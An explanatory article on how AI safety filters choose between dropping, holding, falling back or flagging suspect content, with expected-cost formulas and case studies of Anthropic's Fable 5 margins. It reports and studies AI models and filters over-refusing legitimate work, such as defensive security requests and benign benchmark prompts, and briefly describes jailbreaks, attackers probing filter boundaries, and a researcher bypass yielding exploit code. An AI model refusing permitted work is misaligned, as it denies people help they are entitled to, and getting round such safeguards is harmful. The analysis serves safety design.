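# Drop, hold or flag: how AI safety filters should act when they may be wrong

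## What can a safety filter do with suspect content, and which of its actions can be undone?

An AI safety filter automatically checks what people send to an AI model, or what the model produces, and acts when the content looks harmful. Most filters are classifiers, which are smaller models trained on examples of allowed and forbidden content. They look for content such as instructions for biological weapons, working attacks on computer systems, or sexual images of children. Companies use these filters alongside models that are already trained to refuse many requests.

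When a safety filter fires, the service can block the content, delay it, pass the request to a weaker model, or deliver the content and make a note. It can undo some of these actions if the filter was wrong, but an action's name is a poor guide to whether it can be undone.

### Where the filters sit

The obvious places for a filter to check are the user's prompt and the model's finished answer. Microsoft offers both checks on Foundry, its platform for businesses building products on AI models. For agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software), a filter there can also scan what the agent is about to send to a tool and what the tool sends back, since harmful material need not come from the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for users of the company's Claude models, warns that its checks also cover files, web search results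 and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can set them off.

A filter can also run while the model is still writing. Language models produce text in small units called tokens, and chat services usually show them as they are produced. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in batches of tokens, each time in the context of the prompt. That context helps the filter catch disguised content, such as a seemingly harmless reply about "food flavorings" when the prompt told the model to use those words for chemical reagents.

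A filter can also respond to an account's history. OpenAI said that, for its GPT-5.6 models, a high volume of risky-looking cybersecurity or biology requests could trigger temporary checks on every request from that account, whatever the topic. Activity in Codex, its coding tool, could trigger checks in ChatGPT, and vice versa.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

A classifier produces a numerical score. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, describes two scores for each type of harm, both from 0 to 1. The probability score reflects how likely the content is to be harmful in that way, and the severity score reflects how severe the harm would be. The two scores can rank content differently. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example that "The robot punched me" may get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed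 me up", although the slashing is arguably worse. A filter that uses only the probability score ignores that difference in severity.

People choose the threshold, which is the score at which the service acts. Gemini developers can block only high-probability content, medium and above, or low and above, or switch the adjustable filters off. In one of Google's sample runs, the developer instructs the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The harassment probability is 0.72, which counts as medium, and the filter blocks the reply under the strictest setting. The "only high" setting would have allowed it.

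Google defines harassment as comments targeting another individual. The universe is not an individual, so this looks like a false positive, which is legitimate content that the filter treats as harmful. The opposite mistake is a leak, or false negative, where harmful content gets past the filter. For a given filter, moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and the right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. In some of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold based on how it would affect users. They set it so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then had people try to get harmful answers past it.

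A company may also make a filter too broad on purpose. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology questions, although it knew that most biologists asking them meant no harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that much of biology is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Building a filter precise enough to tell the cases apart would have delayed the release by weeks or months. So the company included a safety margin, a band of probably benign requests that the filter blocks anyway so that fewer harmful ones get through.

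### Why most alarms can be false

Even without a safety margin, a filter that seldom errs can be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them are harmful. The filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. (These numbers are illustrative. The 0.05% is at least realistic: it equals the refusal rate on harmless queries that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives for a month of real traffic.)

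- True alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95, which leaves 5 leaks.
- False alarms: 999,900 × 0.0005, or about 500.
- Legitimate share of all flagged requests: 500 / 595, or about 84%.

So the filter handles 99.95% of legitimate requests correctly, and yet about five out of six people it flags have done nothing wrong. If $p$ is the share of requests that are harmful, $c$ the share of those that the filter catches and $f$ the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags, then

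$$\text{legitimate share of flags} = \frac{(1-p)f}{(1-p)f + pc}$$

When $p$ is tiny, legitimate requests so outnumber harmful ones that even a very small $f$ produces many more false alarms than true ones. If only $p$ changes, so that 10,000 of the million requests are harmful, the same filter gives 9,500 true alarms and 495 false ones, and only 5% of the flagged requests are legitimate. The 84% therefore depends on the traffic as much as on the filter. A real service can only estimate it, because it has no full count of the harmful requests its filter misses.

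The response to a flag matters so much because, in the example, it mainly affects legitimate users. Some systems are designed with this in mind. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and flags roughly 10% of it. Of the million requests above, it would flag 100,000, at most 100 of them harmful, so refusing them all would block at least 99,900 harmless requests. The system instead sends flagged requests to a more accurate classifier, and most of the users never learn of it.

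Looking at an account over time helps too, because several flags are better evidence than one. The gain is limited, because a security researcher who sets off one false alarm will probably set off more for the same reason. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research and defensive work.

### Six responses, from mild to harsh

| Response | What the service does | Everyday example |
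|---|---|---|
| Allow-and-flag | Delivers the content and records or signals the suspicion | A mail program shows a message under a banner warning of a possible scam |
| Hold | Delays the content until a further check releases or rejects it | A bank pauses a card payment until the customer confirms it by text |
| Fallback | Sends the request to a less capable model, which answers instead | A pharmacist declines to sell a strong painkiller and offers a weaker one |
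| Drop | Blocks the request or the answer, so that nothing arrives | A website rejects a comment containing a banned word |
| Suspension | Shuts the user out, for a while or for good | A library freezes a borrower's card |
| Report | Passes the case to the police or another authority | A bank tells the authorities about a suspicious transfer |

AI companies use all six. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes an "annotate" mode for some of its filters. In this mode, the developer's program receives the text and a marker that the filter detected something, and the developer decides what to do.

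OpenAI may hold a response by delaying the stream of text to a user while it runs extra checks. Its developer guide describes this delay as an "initial, lower-consequence intervention". The user sees no text unless the content passes. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean the user has broken the rules.

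When a cybersecurity or biology request to Claude Opus 5.5 is flagged, the service normally reruns it on an older, weaker model, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. Users can turn off this automatic switch. If they do, the conversation pauses when a request is flagged, and they choose whether to edit the message or send it to the weaker model themselves. Anthropic drops requests that try to extract the model's internal reasoning, without rerunning them on another model.

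Suspensions and reports affect the person, not just the single request. Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) describes a rule from November 2026 under which OpenAI warns people who ask ChatGPT for material that sexualizes children, directs them to specialized support and suspends their account for 24 hours. Repeat offenders risk losing their account permanently. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents these steps as a way to interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) gives the number of referrals for that quarter, but the company provided no baseline, so it is hard to tell whether that is many.

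The order in the table reflects the user's point of view. It is rough, because dropping a trivial question harms the user less than holding an urgent one.

### Four tests of recoverability

An intervention is recoverable if someone can undo its effect on a legitimate user in time, and at a cost that leaves most of the value intact. Four tests help to decide whether that is so:

1. Does the user know that something happened?
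2. Does the content still exist?
3. Can someone reverse the decision?
4. Does the reversal come in time?

Email quarantine is probably the most familiar hold, and its effects depend heavily on the settings. In Microsoft's version, recipients are notified about quarantined mail only if an administrator has set up notifications. Otherwise they have to think to check a separate portal. Each message is kept until an expiry date, after which nobody can recover it. The policy determines whether recipients can release a message themselves or must ask an administrator. By default, they cannot see messages classed as malware or high-confidence phishing.

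Suppose the message is a job offer that lapses on Friday. The filter quarantines it on Wednesday, the recipient finds it on Thursday and requests its release, and the administrator approves the request on Monday. By then the offer has lapsed, even though the recipient knew about the message, the filter kept it and the administrator reversed the decision. A hold that is meant to be temporary has the same effect as a drop if it lasts past the message's deadline.

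Users can also recover easily from some drops that look final. When Google's filter blocks a Gemini request, the service withholds the blocked content and returns an error with a suggestion to modify the input and retry. The user still has the prompt, or can retype it in a minute, and the model can write another answer. Anthropic notes that editing a message before retrying often helps. This kind of drop does little harm to a legitimate user because the lost content is easy to replace.

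That stops being true when the lost work took hours to make, or when retries count against the user. OpenAI warned that further activity that looks risky could extend the period of account-wide checks, so someone who keeps rewording an innocent question may be prolonging them.

Notice comes first in the list because people can't contest a decision they don't know about. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that altered the model's answers without telling the user when the system flagged possible distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival model). Anthropic disclosed this in one paragraph of a 319-page document, and Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from researchers and developers within hours of the release. They objected that hidden degradation could distort evaluations, because a researcher would record the weakened answers as the model's real performance (WinBuzzer, 2026). Anthropic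 apologized and switched to a visible fallback, although attackers can probe a visible safeguard more easily and the change could mean more false positives while the classifiers improve.

Some actions can't be undone for mundane reasons. OpenAI encourages developers to attach an identifier to each of their end users, so that it can block one person instead of the developer's whole organization. But OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a false positive is permanent for that identifier, however good the user's case. OpenAI's limits on cybersecurity access are milder and last seven days. OpenAI tells users who need access back sooner to contact support, but this only helps if the appeal is decided before the seven days are up.

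### Delivered information cannot be recalled

All four tests concern the user whom the filter stopped, but an action that is fully recoverable for that user can still be irreversible for everyone else. Allow-and-flag passes every test because the user loses nothing. If it lets through a working method for causing harm, however, no later decision can take that method away from someone who has read or copied it.

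Anthropic's filters can stop a reply partway through, but the user has already received the earlier part. OpenAI's delayed streaming avoids this by showing nothing until the check is complete, but it makes legitimate users wait. A fallback to a weaker model is meant to limit the harm to both the user, who still gets some answer, and the public, which is exposed only to what the weaker model can provide. This works to the extent that the weaker model lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic says that Opus 5, which receives Fable 5's blocked biology questions, does lack it.

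The gravest known case of the opposite problem, a failure to report, involves OpenAI. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent misuse. Human reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning, and the company banned the account but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the account's owner killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, according to the police allegations in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the suspect had used a second account, which the company discovered only after the suspect's name became public. She added that OpenAI would refer such an account to the police under its newer, more flexible criteria.

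Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI could have lifted the ban at any time if it had been a mistake, though the suspect got around it. It could also have reversed its decision not to report at any time during those eight months, but not afterward. A mistaken report is hard to undo too, because the company can withdraw its suspicion but cannot make the police forget an innocent user's name and conversations.

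## How should a service choose when the two kinds of mistake cost different amounts?

A service cannot avoid both leaks and false positives, so it has to decide which to risk more often. The standard method is to compare the expected harm of each response, meaning the average harm it would cause over many similar cases. Under this method, a tiny chance of disaster can outweigh the near certainty of annoying someone.

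### Putting a price on each response

Suppose a filter suspects an item, and let $p$ be the chance that the item is harmful. Because the item has already set off the filter, $p$ is usually much higher than the harmful share of all traffic. Let $D$ be the loss from dropping a legitimate item and $L$ the loss from a leak, in the same units.

Dropping an item does damage only if the item was legitimate, so its expected damage is $(1-p)D$. Allow-and-flag does damage only if the item was harmful. Later action, such as freezing an account or warning a victim, may still prevent a share $s$ of that damage, so the expected damage is $pL(1-s)$.

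Holding has more parts. The service pays $r$ for a review, whatever the item turns out to be. A legitimate item suffers a delay that costs $d$, and with probability $w$ the reviewer wrongly rejects it, which costs $D$ as before. A harmful item gets past the reviewer with probability $m$, which costs $L$. Altogether:

$$\text{cost of holding} = r + (1-p)(d + wD) + pmL$$

Now for some numbers, all of them purely illustrative. Let $D = 10$ and $L = 1{,}000$, so that a leak is a hundred times as bad as a wrongful drop. Later action can prevent a fifth of the harm ($s = 0.2$), a review costs 0.5, a delay costs 1, and the reviewer makes each kind of mistake 5% of the time ($w = m = 0.05$). The expected costs are then:

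- drop: $10(1-p)$
- allow-and-flag: $800p$
- hold: $0.5 + 1.5(1-p) + 50p = 2 + 48.5p$

If the item is almost certainly legitimate, the expected loss is close to zero for allow-and-flag, 2 for holding and 10 for dropping. The loss from allow-and-flag rises fastest as $p$ increases, and it exceeds the loss from holding once $p$ passes $2/751.5$, or about 0.27%. The loss from holding exceeds the loss from dropping once $p$ passes $8/58.5$, or about 13.7%. The service should therefore allow and flag the item when $p$ is below 0.27%, hold it when $p$ is between 0.27% and 13.7%, and drop it when $p$ is higher.

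A service with no reviewers would have to switch directly from allow-and-flag to dropping at about 1.2%. Reviewers can check some items below that threshold that would otherwise have gone out unchecked, and let through many legitimate items above it that the service would otherwise have dropped.

### When a leak is a thousand times worse

Suppose the filter is meant to catch help with biological weapons instead of, say, insults, so $L$ rises to 1,000,000 while everything else stays the same. The threshold for switching from allow-and-flag to holding falls to about 0.00027%, and the threshold for switching from holding to dropping falls to about 0.016%, or one chance in 6,250.

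| Chance that the item is harmful | Cost of a leak | Allow-and-flag | Hold | Drop | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 10.0 | Allow-and-flag |
| 1% | 1,000 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 9.9 | Hold |
| 16% | 1,000 | 128 | 9.8 | 8.4 | Drop |
| 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 80 | 7.0 | 10.0 | Hold |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 800 | 52 | 10.0 | Drop |
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 502 | 9.9 | Drop |

The 16% row matches the earlier example of a filter whose alarms were false about five times out of six. In that row, dropping has the lowest expected loss even with the smaller value of $L$, so a high share of false alarms doesn't by itself prove that a service is blocking too much.

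The formulas for the two switching points explain why they move. Allow-and-flag gives way to holding at roughly

$$p \approx \frac{r + d + wD}{L(1-s-m)}$$

The numerator is the harm done by holding a legitimate item. The denominator, $L$, is the harm a review would prevent if the item were harmful. When $L$ grows a thousandfold, the review is justified even if the chance that the item is harmful is a thousand times smaller.

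Holding gives way to dropping at

$$p = \frac{D(1-w) - d - r}{mL + D(1-w) - d}$$

Here the numerator is the loss the service avoids by holding a legitimate item instead of dropping it. The most important term in the denominator is $mL$, the harm from items that the reviewer misses, which was 50 in the first case and is 50,000 in the second. When a leak does that much harm, a reviewer who misses one harmful item in twenty is reliable enough only for items that the filter barely suspects.

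When the stakes are very high, making reviews more accurate therefore matters much more than making them cheaper. Free reviews would raise the threshold only from 0.016% to 0.017%. Cutting the miss rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 0.16%, so the service could hold many items that it would otherwise have to drop.

The other values can change the answer too. Suppose $L = 1{,}000$ again. If later action can undo 90% of the harm, as when a bank can usually reverse a fraudulent payment, allow-and-flag has the lowest cost up to about 3.9%. If instead the item is urgent, holding never has the lowest cost once the cost of delay passes about 8.4, because a late answer is worth little more than no answer.

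### The value of not deciding yet

The idea of a third choice for uncertain cases is much older than today's AI filters. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an item. The option to decline is called a reject option, although "rejecting" an item in this sense is closer to holding it than to dropping it.

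Under Chow's rule, the system finds the most likely class and declines to choose if that class's probability is below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with declining. For example, if either kind of error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of 0.1, the system should decline whenever $p$ is between 10% and 90%. In the filter example, one error is much worse than the other, so the range for declining is lower, from 0.27% to 13.7%. The service drops items above that range, even though those just above 13.7% are far more likely to be innocent than harmful.

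Declining to judge is useful only if someone else can judge better. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008) give the example of a tumor diagnosis, where a mistake has severe consequences and a reliable answer takes scientific expertise. An expert can look at the scan again or order another test, but a reviewer who sees only the same ambiguous prompt may learn nothing new. If the reviewer in the first example did no better than a coin toss, holding would never have the lowest expected loss.

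Economists have studied the related problem of whether to do something irreversible now or wait and learn more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own. Many people call this option value, but environmental economists prefer "quasi-option value" because they use "option value" for something else.

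The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that someone could clear for farming. If the owner waits to find out what the forest is worth, clearing it will yield 140 whatever the answer. Keeping it will yield 320 in total if it turns out to be very valuable and 60 if it turns out to be worth little. If both outcomes are equally likely, waiting and then making the better choice is worth 230 on average, while promising now to keep the forest forever is worth only 190. Clearing it immediately is therefore justified only if that yields more than 230. An analyst who forgot about the option to wait would wrongly approve clearing at yields between 190 and 230.

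For a filter, this seems to favor blocking, because a service can release a dropped item later but cannot recall one that somebody has already read. It can also loosen a strict filter later, but tightening a loose one does nothing about what has already leaked.

But blocking can be irreversible too. A job offer may expire in quarantine, or a company may lose the hour in which it could have stopped an intruder. The OECD describes the same conflict in climate policy, where acting now may spend money that can't be recovered and waiting may allow warming that can't be reversed. Option value can therefore be a reason to block or to allow, and the service has to estimate how much permanent loss each mistake would cause. Option value favors caution when the user can ask again next week, but much less so when they need the answer today.

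Holding an item is useful mainly because the service can still choose, for a while, whether to release or drop it. But the delay usually hurts the user more with each hour, while a harmful item stays just as harmful.

Option value may also matter less than the basic estimates. In a study of Costa Rican forests cited by the OECD, Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that option value justified more conservation, but that getting the ordinary values right mattered considerably more. A service that has only guessed at $D$ and $L$ should probably improve those guesses before trying to account for the value of waiting.

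### What the sums leave out

The comparison assumes that $p$ is known, but a filter produces a score. The score equals $p$ only if the filter is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of items with a score of 0.9 are harmful, and likewise for other scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proves that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes using a separate threshold for each class.

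A large $L$ puts the threshold at a tiny $p$, where calibration is hardest to check. If one item in 6,250 is harmful, a service would have to label about 62,500 items with similar scores to find ten harmful ones. The result would hold only for the traffic it came from, because the same filter's alarms are more often correct when there are more attackers.

The losses also fall on different people. The blocked user bears $D$, strangers may bear $L$, and the company pays for the review. No one bears the total, and a company has reason to count its own share most carefully. It may lose little when one frustrated customer gives up, and a great deal when a leak makes the news. If nobody can trace a leak back to the company, it has more reason to avoid frustrating customers than to prevent leaks.

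Users also change what they do when a filter keeps stopping them. They may split a task into vague pieces, leave out the context that would have explained it, or move to another service. If that service has weaker filters, the first company has lost a customer without making anyone safer.

Attackers adapt even more deliberately. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the reviewer, an attacker who tries 14 times has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A filter is therefore more likely to miss a persistent attacker than a single item, and a service that sees repeated attempts should not treat each one as new. Attackers also learn where the filter's boundary lies by retrying, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for at first hiding Fable 5's distillation safeguard, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

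The most serious problem is that $L$ has to be guessed, because nobody has a record of AI-assisted pandemics from which to calculate an average loss. Raising $L$ from a million to a billion lowers the threshold for dropping from one chance in 6,250 to about one in six million. Almost any question about viruses could fail that test, so the decision would depend far more on the guess about $L$ than on the filter's score. The OECD similarly describes catastrophic climate events as uncertain in scale, timing and probability, but adds that waiting can still help if it reveals something about those probabilities.

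Wrongful blocks can also do great harm, such as by delaying a treatment or keeping a hospital network from being secured in time, but people tend to apply this reasoning only to leaks. If $D$ and $d$ also rise a thousandfold when $L$ goes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the threshold for switching from holding to dropping returns to about 14.5%. A strict threshold is therefore justified only when leaks do far more harm than wrongful blocks.

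### Anthropic's safety margin as a threshold policy

Companies seldom publish numbers like these, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) is unusually open about where the company draws its lines. Its cybersecurity classifier has a safety margin, meaning that it blocks any request that does not look very clearly safe. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and accepted that this would frustrate users so that it could release the model's other abilities widely. A blocked request usually falls back to Opus 4.8, so $D$ is the difference between the two models' answers rather than the loss of an answer.

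The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are unusual prompts that trick a model or its filters. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behavior. If the filter also blocks harmless material close to the dangerous material, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter exposes only harmless material, whereas without the margin it would expose dangerous material. The comparison above of the two kinds of mistake leaves out this benefit because it treats each item separately.

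In a follow-up, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Why it is there | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Helps attackers far more than defenders, or could do very great harm | Ransomware, sabotage of water or power systems, evading antivirus software | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Normal work for professionals, but designed to imitate an attack | Testing a system by breaking into it, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trustworthy people |
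| Low-risk dual use | Tends toward defense | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Little or no chance of abuse | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, responding to a break-in | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

These categories combine $p$ and $L$. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection, so a request for one isn't proof of bad intent. It blocks them anyway because the possible harm is so high. In the high-risk category, whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends mostly on who is asking and whether they have permission, and a classifier can't determine either from the text alone.

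Anthropic also compares Fable 5 with what people can already get elsewhere. It treats searching for software flaws as high-risk if other widely available models could not find them, and low-risk if they could. This makes sense because $L$ should include only the harm that a leak adds. The line between the categories should therefore move whenever a competitor releases a better model, even for the same request from the same person.

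An incident in June 2026 shows how hard that principle is to follow. Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic, every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5, so the added harm was probably close to zero. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and admitted that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

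That looks like a bad trade if we consider only the added harm. But seeming to tolerate a leak was much worse for Anthropic than the leak itself. The US government had imposed export controls after learning of the Amazon report, which led Anthropic to take the model offline for everyone.

Later versions made a finer distinction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the model may look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which they usually distribute it. Defenders normally have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program, so the distinction gives the filter some evidence about who is asking without relying on alarming words. Anthropic concedes that it isn't perfect, since people sometimes have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program. Anthropic still chose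 a wider margin for this model because its hacking abilities had grown.

A better classifier can also shrink the margin without letting more leaks through. Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than 5.1 in early tests, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). At least some of the earlier blocks therefore came from an imprecise filter that Anthropic had not yet had time to improve.

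### Who pays for a wide margin?

The case for a wide margin depends on how capable the model is. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a filter so strict that asking "What is protein?" switched the user to a weaker model, though a few days later it no longer did. It calls Anthropic's caution understandable because, without safeguards, Fable 5 would have the hacking abilities of Mythos, which the company had considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic also argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

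Some people hindered by the filter accepted part of this argument. Matt Suiche, a veteran security specialist, complained that Fable 5 treated a request to write secure code as cybersecurity work and passed it to the weaker model. He still thought it better to block too much at first and relax later than to start too loose, according to cnBeta's Chinese news report *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026). This is the option-value argument, and it is persuasive as long as the company does relax the filter and the people affected can tolerate the delay.

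Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the security training organization SANS Institute, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 automatically rerouted his routine work on incident response, attack detection and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as a benign use, so the filter's safety margin extended well beyond doubtful cases to work the company specifically wanted to allow.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest argument that this kind of caution can backfire. It examines 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three AI models from 2024 refused 12.2% of these requests. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weak points that an attacker might use, and zero for log analysis, which sounds much less like hacking.

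The researchers argue that refusals burden defenders rather than attackers, because defenders work with restricted models while attackers can choose unrestricted ones. Their figures don't measure today's filters, because the models were old, the refusals came from the models themselves, and the researchers counted vague advice as a refusal. But the same problem seems likely to affect filters, because a defender has to use the same words as an attacker.

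How much a block takes from attackers depends on what else they can use. If an unrestricted model can do the same job, a block hinders defenders and adds almost no safety. If only the restricted model can do it, the block denies attackers something valuable and may be justified even if it harms defenders considerably. When export controls took Fable 5 away altogether, about 100 security leaders argued that the ban disarmed defenders while a Chinese competitor filled the gap (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). A filter is milder than a ban, since most users keep the model for most purposes, but its value also depends on whether attackers have a substitute.

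A service can reduce the conflict by learning more about the person asking, but it doesn't seem to help when users tell the model they are authorized. In the competition data that Campbell and colleagues studied, the models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization (for example, that the user was on the defending team) and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these statements and retried the same tasks, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, in which attackers often pose as security professionals. Honest users then have a reason to say less about what they are doing, which leaves the filter with even less information.

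Checking identity outside the conversation gives better evidence. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security professionals who apply and qualify, with filters that block less. Verification lowers $p$ for a given person but doesn't change the threshold. Suppose a request to write an exploit has a 20% chance of being harmful when it comes from a stranger and a 0.1% chance when it comes from a vetted professional. With $L = 1{,}000$, the service should drop the stranger's request and allow and flag the professional's, even if the wording is identical. With $L = 1{,}000{,}000$, it should drop both, because 0.1% is still above the 0.016% threshold. Better vetting would have to reduce the professional's $p$ by more than a factor of six before the service should hold the request instead of dropping it.

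## How often do filters stop legitimate requests?

Published rates of over-refusal (refusing or blocking legitimate requests) range from 0.05% to more than 70%, mainly because they measure different things. Benchmarks measure how often a model refuses specially written prompts, while companies' traffic data measure how often it refuses everyday requests. Neither measures the share of people who get stopped at some point, which is probably what users most want to know.

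### From requests to people

A tiny rate per request can become a large one per person. Let $f$ be the chance that a filter wrongly stops one legitimate request. If that chance is the same for every request, a person who makes $n$ requests gets stopped at least once with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

The table below uses two rates for Anthropic's filters that block help with weapons. Cunningham and colleagues give 0.05% of queries for the 2026 version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.38% of conversations for an earlier version, and a conversation may contain several requests.

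| Legitimate requests | At 20 per working day | Stopped at least once if $f$ = 0.05% | Stopped at least once if $f$ = 0.38% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Half a day | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 100 | A week | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1,000 | Ten weeks | 39% | 98% |
| 5,000 | A year | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Even at the lower rate, someone who makes 20 requests every working day gets two or three false positives a year. If an agent calls a model 200 times per job, the filter wrongly interrupts nearly one job in ten.

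The risk varies between users, because a chemist sets off a weapons filter more often than a poet does. Suppose the average false positive rate stays at 0.05%, but all the false positives fall on 2% of users. The rate for that group is then 2.5%, and 92% of them are stopped at least once within 100 requests, while no other users are stopped. The share of all users affected is 1.8%, compared with 4.9% when everyone faces the same risk, although the filter makes just as many mistakes. So even when few users are affected, the service may barely work for those few. A company could check for this by counting how many accounts its filter stops each month and how often it stops each one.

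### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

Most research on over-refusal uses prompts that people or models have written to provoke it. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 250 hand-written harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program), that share vocabulary with harmful ones. It also includes 200 harmful counterparts, such as how to kill a person, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless questions alone.

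Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst on questions with an explicitly safe setting, such as how to build a weapon in the video game Minecraft, fully refusing 24 of the 25 questions of this type. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 questions (6.4%), 13 of which concerned private details of fictional characters. The researchers concluded that the models were reacting to individual words. After this and other criticism, Meta dropped the standing instructions it had supplied with Llama 2. Without them, full refusals fell to 14%.

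Writing prompts by hand is slow, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated it. Mixtral, a model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful prompts and then turned each one into five harmless prompts that might still provoke a refusal. Three other models voted on whether the results were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, of which Claude 2.1 refused 73%.

The researchers also compiled a harder set of about 1,000 prompts that at least three leading models had already refused. A high refusal rate on this set is partly a result of this selection. The set is useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a model refuses ordinary users.

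Newer models refuse few of the harmless questions in older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026 on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets. The models themselves refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the harmless questions in XSTest, but between 15.2% and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set. Opus 5 had the lowest rate on XSTest, at 0.4%, but refused 15.7% on FalseReject, so a model's over-refusal rate means little without the name of the test.

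Jordan also used the status codes that each company returns to separate the model's refusals from the filter's blocks. On OR-Bench's hard set, Anthropic's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5, and the model refused another 6.2%. The filter therefore caused nearly three quarters of the refusals that appeared to come from the model. Across all the test sets, the filter stopped 517 of the 5,914 prompts labelled benign, or 8.7%. Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, had no filter blocks before or during its replies, but the model itself refused 32.8% of the hard set. Users of a lightly filtered model may therefore still get more refusals than users of a heavily filtered one.

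Tests that use single prompts can also understate how often models refuse acceptable requests in a conversation. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares models' responses to 340 harmless single prompts with their responses to 30 scenarios, such as a student debating controversial issues for an ethics course. Each scenario has 20 prompts that are acceptable in that setting. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the single prompts but answered only a little over 60% of the scenario prompts. Qwen2-VL refused 27% of the single prompts and about 70% of the scenario prompts.

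The test may exaggerate the problem, because the models received the description of the scenario only at the start. Each later prompt came with at most four of the model's own recent responses. Many of the prompts are unsafe outside their scenario, so some refusals may have been reasonable given the missing context. A filter that checks a message without the rest of the conversation also lacks this context.

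### Do safer models refuse more?

Cui and colleagues tested 32 models and found that those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

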